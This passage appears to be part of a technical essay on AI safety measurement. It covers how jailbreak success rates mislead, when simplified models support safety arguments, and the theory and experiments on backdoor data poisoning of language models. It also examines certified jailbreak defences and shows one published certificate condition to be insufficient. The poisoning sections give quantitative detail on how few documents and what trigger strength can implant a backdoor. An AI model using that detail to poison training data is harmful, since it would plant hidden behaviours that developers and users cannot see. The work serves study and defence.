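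Safeguards therefore need less computation and mistakenly refuse fewer requests from most users, but the burden has shifted to professionals whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A vaccine researcher and a weapon maker may send identical requests, like the nurse and the poisoner who ask about the same lethal dose. Anthropic addresses this by verifying who is asking and giving approved researchers looser safeguards. In the terms of Tsipras and colleagues' task, verification adds a strong feature that an attacker can't change just by rewording a request.

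### Why success rates are hard to compare

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, October 2026) used different judging methods to score eight attacks on three small models. The success rates are out of date because two of the models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, are from 2023, but the problems with measuring them still apply.

Translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when a program only looked for refusal phrases. When a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, the rate was 2.7%. The same attack thus ranked first of eight by one method and last by the other. Many of the apparent successes were useless, and on Vicuna 31 of the 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English. (Biroli's audit of his own judges found similar disagreement.)

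Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded 64% of the time with five parallel searches and up to 25 responses, while an attack based on nested fictional scenes succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five responses and cut the rewriting attack to a single search, its success rate fell to 16% and the rate for fictional scenes rose to 66%.

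Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times without any jailbreak. The search for refusal phrases counted a success on every request, and the language-model judge counted one on 50% of them. One of the researchers read the answers and put the figure at roughly 42%. The model had refused all 50 requests when asked once, so repetition exposed real failures, but relying on the phrase search would have more than doubled their number.

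The choice of requests matters as much. In Franco's study, attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time with Opus 4.8 and never with either Fable model. Attempts to get help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time with Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any model and topic. A test set with more questions about software would make Opus 4.8 look like the least robust of the three, while one with more about manipulation would make it look more robust than Fable 5.1. Schwinn and colleagues recommend measuring each kind of harm separately because developers disagree about what their models should refuse.

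Some published figures measure different things. Franco's rate of 2.72% for Fable 5 is the share of attempts that broke a request, where one attempt may be a whole tree search. The rate of 0.005 per thousand in Cunningham and colleagues' study is based on individual queries, and it counts a success only when one method works on most of a set of questions about weapons. The two rates therefore can't be compared to determine which system is safer. Neither corresponds to robust accuracy in a proof, so neither can confirm or refute the classical theorems' numbers.

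## When a simplified model can be trusted in a safety argument

Developers can't test a language model on every input, so an argument that it is safe usually relies on a simplified model of how it fails. Biologists and economists also study systems that are too complicated to describe exactly, and philosophers of science have asked when the simplified models used in those fields can be trusted.

### Results that survive a change of assumptions

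The biologist Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that scientists should build several models of the same system, each with different simplifications, and look for results that all of them share. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies", he wrote. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, develops the idea with an example about predators and prey. (Robustness here means that a conclusion survives changes to a model's assumptions.)

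In the simplest model, the numbers of prey V and predators P change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the number of new predators per capture. Over time, the populations average V = m/(ab) and P = r/a. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators but more prey. With r = 1, m = 0.5 and a = b = 0.1, the averages are 50 prey and 10 predators. If the pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, they become 70 prey and 8 predators.

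The model also predicts that both populations rise and fall forever, but this prediction fails once the environment can support only a limited number of prey. The pesticide result still holds after that change and others. Weisberg calls such a result a robust theorem and gives four steps for finding one: look for a prediction that different models share, identify the common structure that produces it, interpret that structure as a claim about the world, and find out which disturbances would stop the structure from producing the prediction. The theorem is conditional, so to apply it to a real population, a biologist still has to show that the structure is present and that nothing else overrides it.

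Linear models of adversarial attacks and of distribution shift both imply that fitting noisy labels exactly makes predictions fragile. Both results rely on that exact fit, which pretraining mostly lacks, so the conclusion doesn't apply to pretraining, however many models imply it.

### Models that share a false assumption

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models proves nothing if all the models are false. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the debate that followed. One difficulty is that competing models of a system always have some assumptions in common, so they may agree only because they share a mistake.

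In the classical theory of robustness, the linear account of adversarial examples, the proof that robust learning needs more data, and the proof that robustness can conflict with accuracy all assume a limit on how far an attacker can move each feature. Their agreement is therefore not evidence about an attacker who rewrites the whole request. Similarly, the competing laws for how attack success grows with repeated attempts all assume that the attempts are independent and the defence doesn't change.

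In 2012, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni gave a narrower defence of comparing models. If a result still holds when a modeller replaces one unrealistic assumption with another, it doesn't depend on that assumption. This should raise confidence in the result, provided the assumptions about causes are reasonably realistic. Houkes and colleagues add that having many models that agree has no value in itself, and that disagreement can be just as useful because it shows which assumption changes the result.

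### How something could happen and how it does

*Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) studies models that are extremely simple and highly idealized. Some of these toy models belong to a well-confirmed theory. For instance, a model of the Earth's orbit that leaves out the other planets is part of Newtonian mechanics, so a physicist can calculate how much the omission matters. The paper argues that, under certain conditions, a toy model that belongs to such a theory shows how something actually happens.

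Other toy models have no such theory behind them. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, two kinds of agents live on a grid and move if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours are their own kind. Segregated neighbourhoods form after a few rounds. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but it leaves out income and education, and it can't establish that Chicago became segregated in this way. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that some models of this kind are best understood as showing only how something could happen.

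Most simplified models of language model robustness resemble Schelling's in that no established theory lets us calculate how their results would change if the data were conversations instead of points drawn from Gaussian distributions. An exception is the formula 1 − (1 − p)^K, which gives the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each has probability p of success. The formula follows from probability theory, which also explains how it fails when the attempts aren't independent.

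### Six tests

These debates and the evidence from language models suggest six tests for a simplified model in a safety argument.

1. The model's attacker has the same powers as the real one. A theorem covers only the attackers it defines.
2. Each variable has a counterpart that someone can measure. Otherwise, people can choose its value after seeing the results. The lower bound from the law of robustness, for example, varied 500-fold with the choice of input dimension.
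3. Researchers have checked the key assumption in the system itself. A correct proof from a false premise gives no information about that system, which is the trouble with applying the law of robustness to pretraining.
4. The forecast came before the data and could have failed, so its author had no chance to adjust the model to fit.
5. Someone has compared the model with a rival. Several formulas often fit the same measurements, as with the correlation between attack success and suffix length.
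6. The model has a stated range of validity. Power laws for repeated attempts, for instance, predicted success fairly well over a tenfold range but would probably be less reliable over a thousandfold one.

Few models pass all six tests, though Biroli's barrier model passes several, including a comparison with a rival model and forecasts at temperatures not used to fit it. How many tests a model needs to pass depends on its use. If the model is only used to suggest that an attack might work, a developer can run an experiment to find out. If it's used to show that an attack can't work, the first and third tests are essential, because an error in either could leave a real danger untested.

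### Two models of data poisoning

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data, for instance on web pages that a developer is likely to collect. One aim is to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. Developers need to know whether backdoors become harder to create as training datasets grow, and two simple models lead to opposite conclusions.

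In the first, a model learns a single number, the average of its training targets. The target is 0 in clean documents and 1 in poisoned ones, so with k poisoned documents out of n, the model learns k/n. For 250 poisoned documents in a million, that is 0.00025. Ten times as much clean data reduces it to about a tenth, so only the share of poisoned documents matters.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove a more general version. If a share ε of the data is poisoned and the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the parameters, the parameters move by about

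−εH⁻¹g

where H is the curvature of the loss on clean data and g measures how differently poisoned and clean data pull on the parameters. The clean solution already minimizes the loss, so the resulting damage grows in proportion to ε². The proof requires H to be positive in every direction, which means that clean data must resist any movement of the parameters.

The second model breaks this requirement. Let the score for complying with a request be

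w·x + vt

where x describes the ordinary content of the request and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In gradient descent, each example changes v in proportion to t. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they leave v alone. Each poisoned example raises v by about the step size η for as long as the model still gets such examples wrong. After one pass through data with k poisoned examples, v is about ηk, regardless of the number of clean examples. If complying requires v to reach 4 and η is 0.02, the attacker needs about 200 examples, in a dataset of any size.

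A small change to training can reverse this answer. Suppose each training step also shrinks v by a small fraction ρ, as common penalties on large weights do. In a long training run, v settles at η/ρ times the share of poisoned examples. If ρ is one in a million, v depends on the number of poisoned examples in runs much shorter than a million steps, and on their share in much longer runs.

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) studied backdoor triggers that use a feature absent from clean data. They proved that if the learner finds a classifier that fits the training set, poison included, the attack succeeds once there are enough poisoned examples, even if these are a vanishing share of the total. The sufficient number grows with the *capacity* of the class of models, a measure of how many different labellings it can fit. They also showed that an attacker may not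 need to know the data, because a random direction works as a trigger in a linear model with enough spare dimensions. For some other learning problems, they proved that no backdoor is possible.

### When clean data vary along the trigger

A trigger may also partly resemble ordinary inputs. Suppose clean examples vary along the trigger feature with standard deviation s, and a share π of examples has the trigger at strength α. If a one-feature regression learns to output 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones, its response to the trigger is approximately

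πα² / (s² + πα²)

If s is zero, the response is 1 for any share of poisoned examples. With s = 0.01 and α = 1, it is 0.5 when one example in 10,000 is poisoned and 0.01 when one in a million is. The two simple models therefore differ in their assumptions about how much clean data vary along the trigger, which can be measured.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a Gaussian mixture model with this kind of variation. In a linear classifier, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the attacker's share of the training data, so an attacker with a hundredth of the share needs a trigger ten times as strong. The paper then adds a quadratic unit aligned with the trigger, to represent a network that learns its own features. The required strength then grows only as π^(−1/4), so the same reduction in share requires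 a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Simulations matched both exponents, but they used training points drawn from Gaussians fitted to image collections, so they didn't test the Gaussian assumption.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that a stronger trigger in training can also make poisoned examples easier to classify and so reduce their influence. It allows the trigger's strength to differ between training and use, whereas Seddik and Seddik assume it is the same in both.

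The table compares the simplified models' predictions for a 22-fold increase in dataset size, which is roughly the ratio between the smallest and largest models in the main experiments on this question.

| Model | Poisoned examples needed for the same effect |
|---|---|
| Average of all the data | 22 times as many |
| Trigger absent from clean data, no shrinkage | The same number |
| Trigger absent from clean data, shrinkage and very long training | 22 times as many |
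| Clean data vary along the trigger, linear classifier | 22 times as many, or the same number with a trigger 4.7 times as strong |
| Clean data vary along the trigger, learned feature | 22 times as many, or the same number with a trigger 2.2 times as strong |

### The experiments on poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated every combination three times. The backdoor made a model write meaningless text after a trigger. They judged success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and counted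 an increase above 50 as a clear success.

With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter models and 0.00016% for the largest models. A developer who relied on the averaging model could have dismissed such a small share as harmless.

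In these runs, the larger models also trained on more data. More clean data might dilute the poison, while larger models might learn it from fewer examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) gives some support for the effect of model size. It tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones picked up harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of harmful data. But Souly and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping the model the same. Besides the runs with half and double the data, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. According to the formula they fitted, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution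 that other formulas could also fit the data, but any large effect of dilution would have been obvious.

The theorem of Manoj and Blum therefore anticipated the main result by four years. It predicted the effect of model size less well. The number of examples that the theorem shows to be sufficient grows with capacity, but the number needed in the experiments didn't grow between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since fewer examples may also be enough.

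The theory of Seddik and Seddik fits less well than they suggest. They present it as a mechanism for the near-constant number, but their formulas require a fixed share when the trigger is fixed, and the experiments used the same trigger at every model size. Their explanation would hold only if the largest models responded to the trigger about 2.2 times as strongly as the smallest.

### Where the trigger model fails

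The linear model with a trigger feature also predicts how the learning rate affects the number of poisoned examples needed. If each poisoned example raises v by the learning rate η, reducing η to a sixteenth should require 16 times as many examples. When Souly and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, or 4.5-fold. The linear model predicted the direction of the change correctly but greatly overestimated its size.

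The linear model also implies that it shouldn't matter how the poisoned examples are divided among batches, because the effects of examples in the same batch add up. But in experiments with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, the attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that this is because the language model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

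The simplified model's most important failure is its prediction that a backdoor will survive any amount of clean training, which follows from assuming that clean examples do not change v. In the experiments, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly during further clean pretraining and close to zero during long clean fine-tuning, so something in training evidently weakens the link between trigger and behaviour. If the link also weakens during ordinary pretraining, the share of poisoned documents could start to matter in much longer runs. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees nearly 60 times as much text as the largest model in these experiments, so the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant at that scale.

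An attacker also needs the backdoor to survive safety training, which none of the simple models includes. In simulated safety training, 50 to 100 examples of the desired behaviour greatly weakened a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training nearly eliminated one in Pythia. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors in larger models survived safety training, and say their own experiments don't settle the question. Their result supports the warning that a tiny share of bad data isn't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model.

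The averaging model is more accurate for a different kind of harm, which involves no trigger. Halder and colleagues corrupted a share of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. This damage depended on the share through a power law, but the exponent wasn't a whole number, so the smooth theory's prediction of ε² was wrong.

They then looked for assumptions that would produce such an exponent. In their explanation, much of the useful signal comes from rare, extreme examples, and training limits the influence of extreme examples to a degree that depends on the amount of poison. The solvable version has two exponents,

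q/(q + 2) and 2 − 2/q

where q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The first applies when the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, and the second when examples are far more plentiful. With q = 4, halving the poisoned share divides the damage by 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, compared with 4 under the smooth theory. This explanation came after the measurements, and its application to real language models is still a hypothesis.

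### A certificate for images

*Randomized smoothing* is a way of proving that an attack can't succeed. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to 2019 work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter on image classifiers. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and uses the label that the classifier gives to most copies.

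A small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the vote by much. If the winning label has a share p of the vote and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change with a Euclidean length below

σ × probit(p)

can make it lose the majority. With σ = 0.5 and p = 97.5%, the certified distance is about 0.98. The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works inside or how the attacker searches. The defender can estimate p by sampling, and the limit on the attacker's changes is explicit.

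### From noise to missing words

Because Gaussian noise can't be added to words, SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and colleagues, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the results. The simplest way to get a guarantee from such a defence is to assume that an adversarial suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed.

The result then depends on k, the number of character changes needed to disable the suffix. Suppose a suffix has 100 characters, each character has a 10% chance of being changed in each copy, and the model refuses whenever the suffix stops working. If five changes are enough, the suffix is disabled in a given copy 97.6% of the time, and the attack succeeds on a majority of 11 copies less than once in ten million tries. If it takes 15 changes, the suffix is disabled in a given copy only 7% of the time, and the attack nearly always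 succeeds. An attacker can also search for suffixes that survive such changes. A persuasive request in plain language may survive them without any search, since typing errors seldom hide its meaning.

The instability assumption is about attacks rather than the model, so testing known suffixes can't establish that it holds for future ones. Cheng and colleagues point out that strong character noise often makes prompts unintelligible before it provides a useful guarantee. Their method instead hides randomly chosen tokens and keeps fixed parts of the prompt, such as the developer's instructions, visible. It doesn't need the instability assumption, because its certificate depends on the measured vote.

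To see how this works, suppose each copy shows the model k of a prompt's N tokens, and the attacker replaces R of them. The share of copies that contain none of the replaced tokens is

Q = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. The attacker can't affect those copies. If the model refuses on a share p of all copies, at least p − (1 − Q) will still lead to refusal after the attack, so refusal keeps its majority whenever

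p > 3/2 − Q

Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, which for two possible outcomes amounts to p > 1 − Q, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens, each of ten copies shows a different one, and the model refuses six of the copies. An attacker who replaces the tokens shown in two of those six may leave only four refusals. Here Q is 0.8 and p is 0.6, so the printed condition certifies the prompt even though the attack can succeed. A safety argument that relied on this condition would rest on a false guarantee, even if every measurement was accurate.

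The correct condition is hard to meet. Since p can't exceed 1, Q has to be above one half. If one token of a 100-token prompt is replaced, each copy can show at most 49 tokens. If 20 tokens are replaced, the length of a typical adversarial suffix, each copy can show at most three. The model then has to refuse on more than 99% of three-token copies, but few harmful requests are recognizable from three random tokens.

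Cheng and colleagues also train the model to recognize harmful requests from partial prompts. On Llama 3, the whole defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. It kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for a character-level defence. These measurements are evidence that the defence works against gradient-based attacks, whether or not the certificate is valid.

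Even a correct certificate would cover only prompts that differ from the original in a limited number of tokens. Rewritten requests, the kind of attack that worked best in the 2026 red-team study of Claude models, may share almost no tokens with the original, so the certificate may not cover them.
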